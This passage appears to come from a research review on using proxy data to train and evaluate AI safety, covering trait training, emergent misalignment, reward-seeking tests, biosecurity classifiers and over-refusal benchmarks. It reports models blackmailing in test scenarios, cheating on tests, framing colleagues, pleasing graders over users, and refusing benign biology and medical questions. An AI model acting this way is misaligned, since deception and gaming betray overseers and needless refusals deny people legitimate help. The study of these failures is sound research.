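A model can look safer simply by refusing more. On OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2 percent in the baseline to 23.9 percent in the model trained on all 12 domains. In everyday chat, it rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which is still low but nearly double the baseline rate.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases that both models had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. But seven of the 20 measured traits that training had rewarded, and the average gain was about 20 points on those seven and about 6 on the other 13. On the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, the difference was close to zero, so refusals may account for most of the improvement there. Refusing can be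 the right response in such tests, and leaving out the refused cases may remove those in which the baseline behaved worst. Even so, 6 points is a better estimate than 11 of how much the model's answers improved on traits that training had not rewarded.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of artificial tests, but the gain on these evaluations is well under half of the headline figure.

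### A replication with open models

OpenAI did not release its data or training tasks, so outsiders had to build their own. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) did this in December for *Beneficial Trait RL*, using OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained it for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. For the ordinary part of the training mix, they used open tasks with checkable answers.

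The main results held up. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of its training, did better on alignment benchmarks and became harder to push into bad behavior with prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Samyani and Jozdien then tried the same approach on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, and got much weaker results.

They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and that newer models may have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits Anthropic's experience with unrevised responses. The choice of base model may also matter. Both clear successes used OpenAI models, and earlier experiments on reward models found that what a model learns from a given set of labels depends strongly on the base model. A developer with a different base model may therefore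 not get OpenAI's results.

### The same examples can teach different values

Any set of examples of a behavior is consistent with several reasons for it. Anthropic showed this with model-spec midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads many synthetic documents about the values its developer wants it to have. Two models read different sets of documents, one explaining a preference for certain cheeses by affordability and the other by pro-American values. Both models then trained on the same examples of cheese preferences. Afterward, each model generalized to the value in its own documents.

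The health comparisons in which the better answer was always longer had the same ambiguity, but here the researchers used it on purpose. A medical developer faces it too with answers that tell patients to see a doctor. A model could learn from them to care about the patient's safety or to avoid blame, and these two motives lead to different answers when a patient can't reach a doctor.

Kutasov and colleagues similarly trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a large set of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and in further experiments the benefit survived reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The models still didn't fully adopt the constitution as their own, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what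 they believe.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had less success. It trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about well-behaved AIs before reinforcement learning focused on capabilities. The benefit did not carry over to realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse on tests that resembled the documents, but that effect also tended to disappear after reasoning training.

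The difference may come from the training that followed the documents. Anthropic next used a fairly small amount of general chat data and, in the further experiments, reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. OpenAI next used reinforcement learning for capabilities, which may have eroded the effect. This is a guess, because the two companies also used different models and documents.

### Emergent misalignment

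Bad behavior can spread from narrow data as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful advice and deceived people in situations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The coding models that learned to cheat on tests and later framed a colleague are another example.

The usual explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, and later training makes some of them more likely. A person who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes a careless or malicious persona more likely everywhere. On this view, training on the health conversations makes a careful, well-meaning persona more likely everywhere.

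Part of the evidence comes from experiments on models' internal activations. Researchers found directions in these activations that correspond to toxic personas, and pushing the activations along these directions made the model misbehave across many tasks. Others found that training on bad advice had suppressed features linked to ordinary helpful advice, and that turning those features back on could restore good behavior. Because these experiments changed the activations and observed the effect, they are better evidence for a shared cause than a correlation between test scores would be.

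Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice to see whether beneficial traits limit the spread. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall in a model without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
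| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Training on the bad medical data made both models much worse at medicine, but in the beneficial-trait model the damage was mostly limited to medicine. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

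A better-controlled test prompted both models to act as bad medical advisers. This lowered the compute-matched baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the beneficial-trait model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompting them to be careful advisers helped both models about equally, so the beneficial-trait model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

If one broad trait explained how models perform on alignment tests, models that do well on one test should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, or 0.063 after they controlled for general capability. A single factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 percent in shuffled data.

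These correlations are above chance but very weak. Most of what determines a model's score on one test is specific to that test, which fits the finding by Golechha and colleagues that most of the misbehavior in their coding models appeared in a single test. A developer therefore can't use a good result on one alignment test to predict the result on another. The persona explanation could still be right, because one change in training can move many scores at once even if finished models differ in unrelated ways.

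### Domain, reward or response quality

A developer with too few medical labels needs to know which part of this training to get right. Three experiments kept the prompts the same and changed how the model was trained to respond to them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while training with the original rewards had improved results on seven of them. Exposure to difficult conversations about health or law therefore produced no significant improvement by itself.

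The third experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had learned only by imitating another model's responses, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* It sometimes blackmailed someone in Anthropic's test scenario, and it was confused about the date. Engels and Nanda found small sets of training prompts for which using a different model's responses removed both problems, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. The behavior seems to have come through the responses in general, including ones that looked harmless, so the remaining data was enough to pass it on.

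The quality of the responses or rewards mattered more in these experiments than the subject of the prompts. OpenAI's two narrow models are consistent with this, because the effects of trait data transferred from health to other domains and from other domains to health. This gives developers a reason to spend a limited budget on a few thousand excellent examples in an easy domain before collecting many mediocre ones closer to the target.

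The theory of labeling-rule shift implies a limit to this argument. Truthfulness and openness to correction mean much the same thing in a clinic as in a classroom, so one rule can serve both domains. But how to weigh a dying patient's wishes against a chance of longer life is a question specific to medicine, and physicians disagree on it. Neither company's study tested whether training general traits teaches a model to make that kind of judgment as clinicians would. HealthBench and similar evaluations test it only in part.

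### Whether the model learned to please graders

Reward-seeking could also explain OpenAI's results. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model might learn to work out what that is and produce it. In the trait conversations, the grader rewarded honesty and caution. A model seeking high scores would then be honest and cautious on other tests too, if it expected their graders to reward the same traits. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) put it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

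Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because a well-meaning model and a grader-pleasing one behave identically whenever the grader rewards good behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained it on synthetic documents that describe the grader as preferring one kind of behavior, and separately on documents that describe the opposite preference. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behavior:

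reward-seeking = rate of a behavior when the model believes the grader wants it − rate when the model believes the grader wants the opposite

If a model takes a shortcut in 70 percent of cases under one belief about its grader and 30 percent under the other, the difference is 40 points. A model that ignored its grader would show a difference of about zero.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The models tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, and on some coding and alignment tasks this tendency grew during training. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even numbers. A late version of the model notices the conflict and chooses to satisfy the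 grader. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack also increased its reward-seeking.

Models can also be wrong about their graders. OpenAI describes cases in which a model could correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model trying to please its grader would then fail a test that a well-meaning model would pass.

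*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so both results may be right.

Reward-seeking is a weaker objection to Anthropic's advice result than to OpenAI's beneficial-trait result. Anthropic's experiment trained the model to imitate written responses, without a grader, although Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model learned directly from a grader, so the objection applies in full, but two findings weaken it somewhat. The gains appeared on data from real use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being graded. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning also caught misbehavior about as well as before or better,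 whereas a model that had only learned to look good might have become harder to monitor.

Neither result is conclusive, because a model may still suspect that it is being graded even in an ordinary conversation. A direct test would apply the contrastive documents to the beneficial-trait model and its baseline. If the trait model stayed honest after reading that its grader prefers flattery, the case that its judgment had really changed would be much stronger. Both companies published their training results before this method appeared.

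The answer also affects how developers should design training data. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using more varied safety data because it generalized better in their experiments. But varied data may favor any strategy that works across many tasks, including both caring about the patient and working out what the grader wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find out which of these two strategies their data encourages.

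## Safer stand-ins for dangerous-capability data

A model needs more than general traits such as honesty to judge where ordinary virology ends and help with a weapon begins. Examples from the dangerous side of that boundary would be most useful, but they can be hazardous to produce and store.

Developers therefore look for data that is safer to hold. They test models with questions about neighboring knowledge, train classifiers on requests that another model wrote from a list of rules, and hope that a model trained to refuse help with common harms, such as fraud, will also refuse help with rare ones. The evidence is strongest for training classifiers on generated requests and weakest for expecting refusals to carry over to other harms.

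### Questions about neighboring knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains questions about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge. These topics fall between the general science its creators wanted models to keep and the material they refused to publish. Two experts from different organizations checked every question, and two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to release.

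The benchmark is useful only if a model that does badly on the neighboring questions also does badly on the hazardous ones. Its makers could check this because they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them private. The two open models they tested each had similar accuracy on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning lowered the smaller model's score on the public biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

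This supports the proxy, but only for two models. The private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they probably resemble those much more than they resemble months of laboratory work.

A low score on the benchmark suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. The score is weaker evidence after unlearning, because the material used for unlearning included the papers on which the biology questions were based. Unlearning also removed too much, since the smaller model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, although its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Researchers still use the benchmark for unlearning, and *ICCU* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions, down from 4,157.

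A high score shows less, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. But when biology experts worked with an early version without safeguards, their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time but falls short of a knowledgeable specialist. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage on virology-related lab work. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps, and so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect.

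Developers also test skills on safer organisms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a task about predicting the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, which doesn't directly bear on human disease. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set a warning threshold of 9.40. Lower scores are better, so Astra's score of 13.13 fell short of the threshold. OpenAI also retired two older stand-ins. In one, early versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable's name. The other treated a second model's predictions as the correct answers, so a high score could mean that Astra had copied that model's mistakes. Anthropic similarly plans to drop a DNA-design test because its automatic grader can reject valid designs and pass ones that wouldn't work.

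### Training classifiers from written rules

Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains one without collecting real dangerous requests. The team first lists permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known attack styles, and mixes in harmless requests from contractors. One classifier screens requests, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

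The labels come from the rules, so experts don't have to judge each example. This saves a great deal of work, but any mistake in the rules spreads to every example written from them. The method also remains hazardous, because the model without safety training produces harmful answers that the company has to keep secure.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That version also refused far too many ordinary requests. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked more than 95 percent of new attacks in an automated test, compared with 14 percent without classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The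 human attacks are more convincing evidence because the automated test is itself a stand-in for a determined attacker.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a much broader classifier, which blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and on exam questions for medical students. The outside testers couldn't tell whether the classifier or some other safeguard caused these refusals.

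Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August, the company rewrote the rules with expert feedback, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Rule-generated data had an advantage here because experts could correct a list of rules instead of relabeling thousands of examples. But a looser threshold would also reduce false alarms, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier's judgment improved. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either research or an attack, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses them.

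OpenAI reports how often Astra itself, apart from its classifiers, gives unsafe answers to severe biology requests and refuses benign ones. Its training data mixed synthetic requests, real traffic, and examples built from threat scenarios. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe requests, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.978 for not refusing benign requests, down from 0.989. If these scores are simple rates, unsafe answers fell from 57 to 2 per thousand severe requests, and unnecessary refusals rose from 11 to 22 per thousand benign ones. The test requests were new but came partly from the same kinds of sources as the training data, so they may not cover kinds of requests that the training data also lacks.

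### Borrowing refusals from other harms

Labels for fraud, harassment and illegal drugs are plentiful, and a model trained on them might learn a general idea of harm that also covers biological weapons. General-purpose classifiers partly depend on this transfer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers pathogens and toxins in a single category, listed with many others such as malware, hate and disinformation. Researchers have tested transfer from cybercrime to violence in a controlled experiment, but the evidence for transfer to biology is indirect.

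The best evidence on how well general safety training covers dangerous biology comes from comparing two Anthropic models. For BioTIER, 15 experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 percent of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps to the extra protections that the company gives its most capable models. If the two models had similar general safety training, which seems likely, that training covered only a small part of the dangerous biology. The models also differ in size, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

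LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports an even worse result for general-purpose classifiers. The company, which makes software for biologists, directly asked Shieldstral, an adaptable classifier, whether content should be refused on biosecurity grounds. Shieldstral's scores ranked threats and legitimate work in the wrong order, so no threshold could separate them well.

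In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), some small models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal but not a weapons risk, more often than questions about hazardous biology. Two models also flagged 83 to 87 percent of benign biology as hazardous. In common harm categories, "illegal" and "harmful" usually coincide, much as length and accuracy did in the health comparisons, so a model trained on them may learn one in place of the other. The study was a weekend project on small models, so this is more a plausible explanation than a finding about current systems.

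### Missed hazards and refused science

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and the results show how differently developers balance the two errors. The table gives figures from the first round.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
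| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

A model can become safer without an equal loss in usefulness. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, it refused 73.5 percent of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5 percent, and its answers to harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were borderline, such as general questions about risky topics.

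One theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the misses by the four strictest models. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. This looks like a coverage gap that many companies share, and a company that writes its test from the same rules as its training data would probably not find it.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on longer research tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard that becomes clear only through data analysis. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the published research and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed hazards. Most combinations refused the legitimate research more often than the concealed hazards.

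The two refusal rates were also closely correlated (0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues take as a sign that refusals depend on wording. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since a stricter safeguard would raise both rates. The higher rate on legitimate research is better evidence, because a safeguard that recognized the underlying hazard should refuse legitimate research less often. But some of the published methods are sensitive, so refusing them isn't always a mistake.

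A refusal rate can't show whether a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, use Youden's J instead:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 95 percent of risky prompts and 90 percent of harmless ones has a J of 0.05, while one that refuses 80 percent of risky prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones has a J of 0.75. In tests of 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787) but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

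The risk labels in RefusalBench are a stand-in for actual risk. Its prompts come in sets of three that describe the same protein-design task with different targets, and a prompt counts as dual-use if the target is a toxin or comes from a listed organism. But a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, so a model may be right to answer a request labeled dual-use.

Cybersecurity safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Defenders also build test exploits to confirm that flaws are real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under OpenAI's access program for selected defenders.

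Better training data can't remove all of these errors because the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out. A classifier that sees only the text may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Verifying users adds the missing information. BioTIER sorts its prompts by who should have access to the material: almost no one, verified scientists, or anyone.

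### One hazardous request in 100,000

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95 percent of hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In 10 million requests:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

false alarms per true alarm ≈ 10,000 / 95 ≈ 105

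Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector could flag only about one in every 105,000 harmless requests. If all the extra refusals in the real traffic from Sharma and colleagues' study were mistakes, there would be about 400 false alarms for each true one under the same assumptions.

This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because so many of their prompts are dangerous. On BioTIER's 398 dangerous and 144 harmless prompts, the same detector would catch about 378 of the dangerous ones and probably raise no false alarms. A sample of 144 harmless prompts is also far too small to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 percent.

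A second check helps a great deal. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide what to block. If a second stage cleared 99 percent of the false alarms in the example and kept 95 percent of the true ones, about 100 false and 90 true alarms would remain. This assumes the second stage doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If alarming words trigger both, many more false alarms will remain.

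How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Passing a student's question to a slightly weaker model does little harm, but banning a researcher's account or stopping an experiment halfway does much more. These harms have to be weighed against the risk that a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI worries less about any single miss because it expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps. If an attacker needed five answers and the detector missed each with an independent 5 percent chance, all five would get through about three times in 10 million. But misses can cluster, as they did in BioTIER, where nearly every model missed the same theme. An attacker whose questions all fell in such a gap would be much more likely to succeed.

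### What outsiders can check

Developers and testers have good reasons to keep the most sensitive data private. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report and shares its biological threat scenarios with selected outside parties. Anthropic redacts its public risk report. Wintermute and colleagues have released two example tasks but restrict access to the full set of 107.

Outsiders can check false alarms much more easily than missed hazards. Any biologist can ask Fable 5 about a metabolic disease and see whether it answers, so users can confirm that the August update helped them, but they can't tell whether it also blocks fewer dangerous requests. This could push developers to reduce refusals at the expense of catching hazards, because customers complain about refusals, while a rise in missed hazards may go unnoticed.

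Published rules help somewhat, since anyone can read HaloGuard's list and notice a missing category, but the list doesn't show how well the classifier follows it. Private tests by an independent organization help more. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind BioTIER, examined Astra before release, including its refusals, and runs a public tracker that shows models' results on dangerous and harmless prompts. Readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgment about prompts they can't see. WMDP's comparison of public and private questions offers a partial check, and other testers could copy it by reporting whether models rank the same way on a public sample and the secret set.

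Such results also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, refusals of dangerous prompts had fallen by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same. Companies can change safeguards without releasing a new model, so an outside audit needs repeating after each change, but the auditors may not know when one happens.

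## Adapting a proxy with unlabeled or few target examples

A developer who lacks preference labels for a target domain usually has other material from it. A hospital may have thousands of unlabeled patient messages, a library of clinical guidelines, and a budget for a few hundred expert labels. Le and colleagues trained their reward models without such material, but using it can close part of the gap between domains.

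### Pseudo-labeling

Pseudo-labeling requires examples from the target domain but no expert judgments of them. A stronger model, called the teacher, stands in for the expert. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared it with simpler ways of adapting a model. For news summaries, it works as follows:

1. Take a news article and its human-written summary.
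2. Have the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, write three new summaries.
3. Label each of the teacher's summaries as better than the human-written one.
4. Train a smaller model to imitate the teacher's summaries, to prefer them to the human-written ones, or both.

The labels in step 3 are based on the assumption that the teacher writes better summaries than the person did, and nobody compares the summaries to check. In medicine, the same procedure would always label the teacher's answer as better than the doctor's.

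The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B and tested three shifts in domain: from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written responses, with five preference-training methods. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a reward model. DPO and ORPO train the model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and KTO does the same with responses individually marked as good or bad. For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's response was better than a human-written one. The table shows how often it preferred Llama's summaries.

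| Training data and method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Human-written Reddit summaries, imitation | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Human-written news summaries, imitation | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries, imitation | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Teacher's news summaries, imitation | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Human Reddit preferences, DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
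| Teacher's news summaries, DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The data mattered more than the training method. Preference training on Reddit data alone gave Llama win rates of 35 to 60 percent on news, depending on the method. With pseudo-labeled news data, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO all reached 78 to 84 percent. With imitation, OLMo also improved, from 39.0 to 70.5 percent. A tenth of the pseudo-labeled data worked about as well as all of it.

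A small generalization gap can be misleading, because a method can get one by doing poorly on the domain it was trained on. DPO and GRPO trained on Reddit preferences both won about 58 percent of comparisons on news, but DPO's gap was 31.8 points and GRPO's was only 3.8, because GRPO did much worse on Reddit.

On cooking questions, pseudo-labeling raised Llama's win rate from 60.1 to 76.0 percent with imitation, but OLMo's only from 64.4 to 66.7. Models trained on engineering answers seemed to transfer well, partly because the judge overlooked their engineering style. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one such model wrote about smoke, flare-ups and oven fires. After the researchers told the judge to penalize answers written in the wrong field's style, win rates fell by 3 to 4 points for Llama models trained only on engineering and rose by 1.6 to 3.5 points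 for those trained with pseudo-labels.

To test transfer from cybercrime to violence, the researchers measured how often OpenAI's moderation filter found nothing unsafe in a response. They conclude that refusals learned on cybercrime don't transfer to violence, but their evidence for this is weak. Llama trained with GRPO on cybercrime data gave safe responses to 39.5 percent of violence requests, but also to only 43.9 percent of cybercrime requests, so it had learned little that could transfer. OLMo trained with KTO on cybercrime labels did learn to respond safely to cybercrime requests, scoring 74.5 percent, and this transferred to violence, where its score rose from 48.2 percent before training to 76.5 percent.

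Pseudo-labels raised Llama's score on violence above 95 percent with every method except PPO. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests, so its responses provided clear refusals, whereas a human label in this dataset only marks one of two responses as safer. Even so, adding DPO after imitation lowered OLMo's score on violence from 95.6 to 63.1 percent. The filter checks only for harmful content, so a model that refused every request would score 100 percent.

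### How much the judge rewards the teacher's style

In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the teacher's news summary over the human-written one 96.5 percent of the time. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would therefore win about 96.5 percent of comparisons, while one that wrote exactly like the human authors would win about half.

The 47-point gain on news breaks down roughly into two parts. Replacing human-written Reddit summaries with human-written news summaries added 19 points, which is the benefit of training in the right domain. Switching from human-written news summaries to ones written by the teacher added another 28, which could reflect better summaries, a style the judge scores higher, or both.

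Karouzos and colleagues argue that the domain accounts for most of the benefit, because training on the teacher's Reddit summaries raised the win rate on news by only 8 points. This result shows that the teacher's summaries have to come from the target domain. But a student trained on Reddit posts may not reproduce the teacher's style when it summarizes news, so the judge's preference for that style could still explain much of the gain.

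The pseudo-labeled student copied its teacher's style. About 10 percent of its summaries followed a stock pattern that opens with "The article discusses" and moves on to what the author argues or recommends. The teacher used the pattern at nearly the same rate, while human authors and Reddit-trained models used it about 0.2 percent of the time. People checked the judge only on the engineering and cooking questions, where it agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The annotators weren't required to have expertise in either subject, so this doesn't show that the judge would agree with a specialist.

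Pseudo-labeling also made the summaries much less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured variety as one minus their average similarity in meaning. Variety was 0.46 for the model that imitated Reddit summaries, 0.30 for the one that imitated human-written news summaries and 0.07 for the one that imitated the teacher's. GRPO preserved more variety on pseudo-labeled data, at 0.25. A patient who asks the same question twice should get the same advice, so low variety isn't always a fault. But it is a problem when physicians reasonably disagree, because the student learns only the teacher's view.

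An earlier medical project, *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), suggests how often a teacher's labels differ from experts' labels. It used GPT-4 to rank eight answers to each of about 100,000 medical questions. When several answers tied for first place, the researchers chose GPT-4's own as the preferred one, which adds to GPT-4's bias toward its own answers that they warn about. Biomedical experts then reviewed 1,000 test pairs and kept 777. They disagreed with GPT-4's preference in 163 of those (21 percent). Current teachers probably make fewer mistakes, but a developer can only find out by having experts check a sample.

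### Without a strong teacher

Sometimes the only available supervisors are weaker than the student and come from another domain. A student that imitates one of them can end up less accurate than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a strong image model on a weak model's labels for photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and this happened for 11 of them.

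Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how far to trust each one. The supervisors train on labeled source data, and each then gives a probability for every possible label of a target example. With three supervisors, the strong model learns from a weighted average:

pseudo-label = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Suppose the supervisors assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to answer A. Equal weights produce a pseudo-label of 0.6, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce 0.75.

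Because RAVEN has no true target labels to show which supervisor is right, it alternates between fitting the strong model to the supervisors' weighted average and adjusting the weights so that the average fits the strong model. At the start of training, this would favor whichever supervisor happened to agree with an untrained model, so RAVEN begins with equal weights and uses only the examples on which all the supervisors agree. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the largest weight.

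In one preference experiment, supervisors trained on helpfulness labels then supervised a larger model on harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the weak model's responses won 59.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 64.0 percent for the RAVEN-trained model and 67.0 percent for a model trained on true labels. RAVEN recovered 59 percent of the gap between weak supervision and true labels.

RAVEN helped much less in medicine. The supervisors learned from Indian medical exam questions, then supervised a 70-billion-parameter medical model on US ones. That model scored 27.7 percent with RAVEN, 27.6 percent with a single supervisor and 36.4 percent with true labels. The supervisors themselves scored 25.7 percent, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, so there was hardly any good supervision to select.

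In the main experiments, the supervisors also differed only in their random starting points. If they had all learned from chat users to prefer reassuring answers about a baby's fever, they would agree on the mistake, and RAVEN would treat that case as an easy example.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model to separate good answers from bad ones in the source domain. It also uses unlabeled target data to make source and target text look alike in the model's internal representation. This aims to reduce the divergence term in the Ben-David bound but does not address λ, the error of the best single rule for both domains. If clinicians and chat users judge answers differently, making their cases look alike leads the model to apply the chat users' standards to clinical cases.

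### Using ordinary text from the target domain

Many domains have plenty of worked solutions or professional writing but few comparisons between answers. The simplest way to use this text is to train the model to imitate it before training on source preferences. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama to imitate human-written summaries from both Reddit and news, which gave a win rate of 57.3 percent on news. DPO on Reddit preferences then raised it to 68.5 percent, Llama's best result without the teacher. The same method gave OLMo a win rate of 66.9 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for DPO on pseudo-labels, so OLMo got most of the benefit without a teacher.

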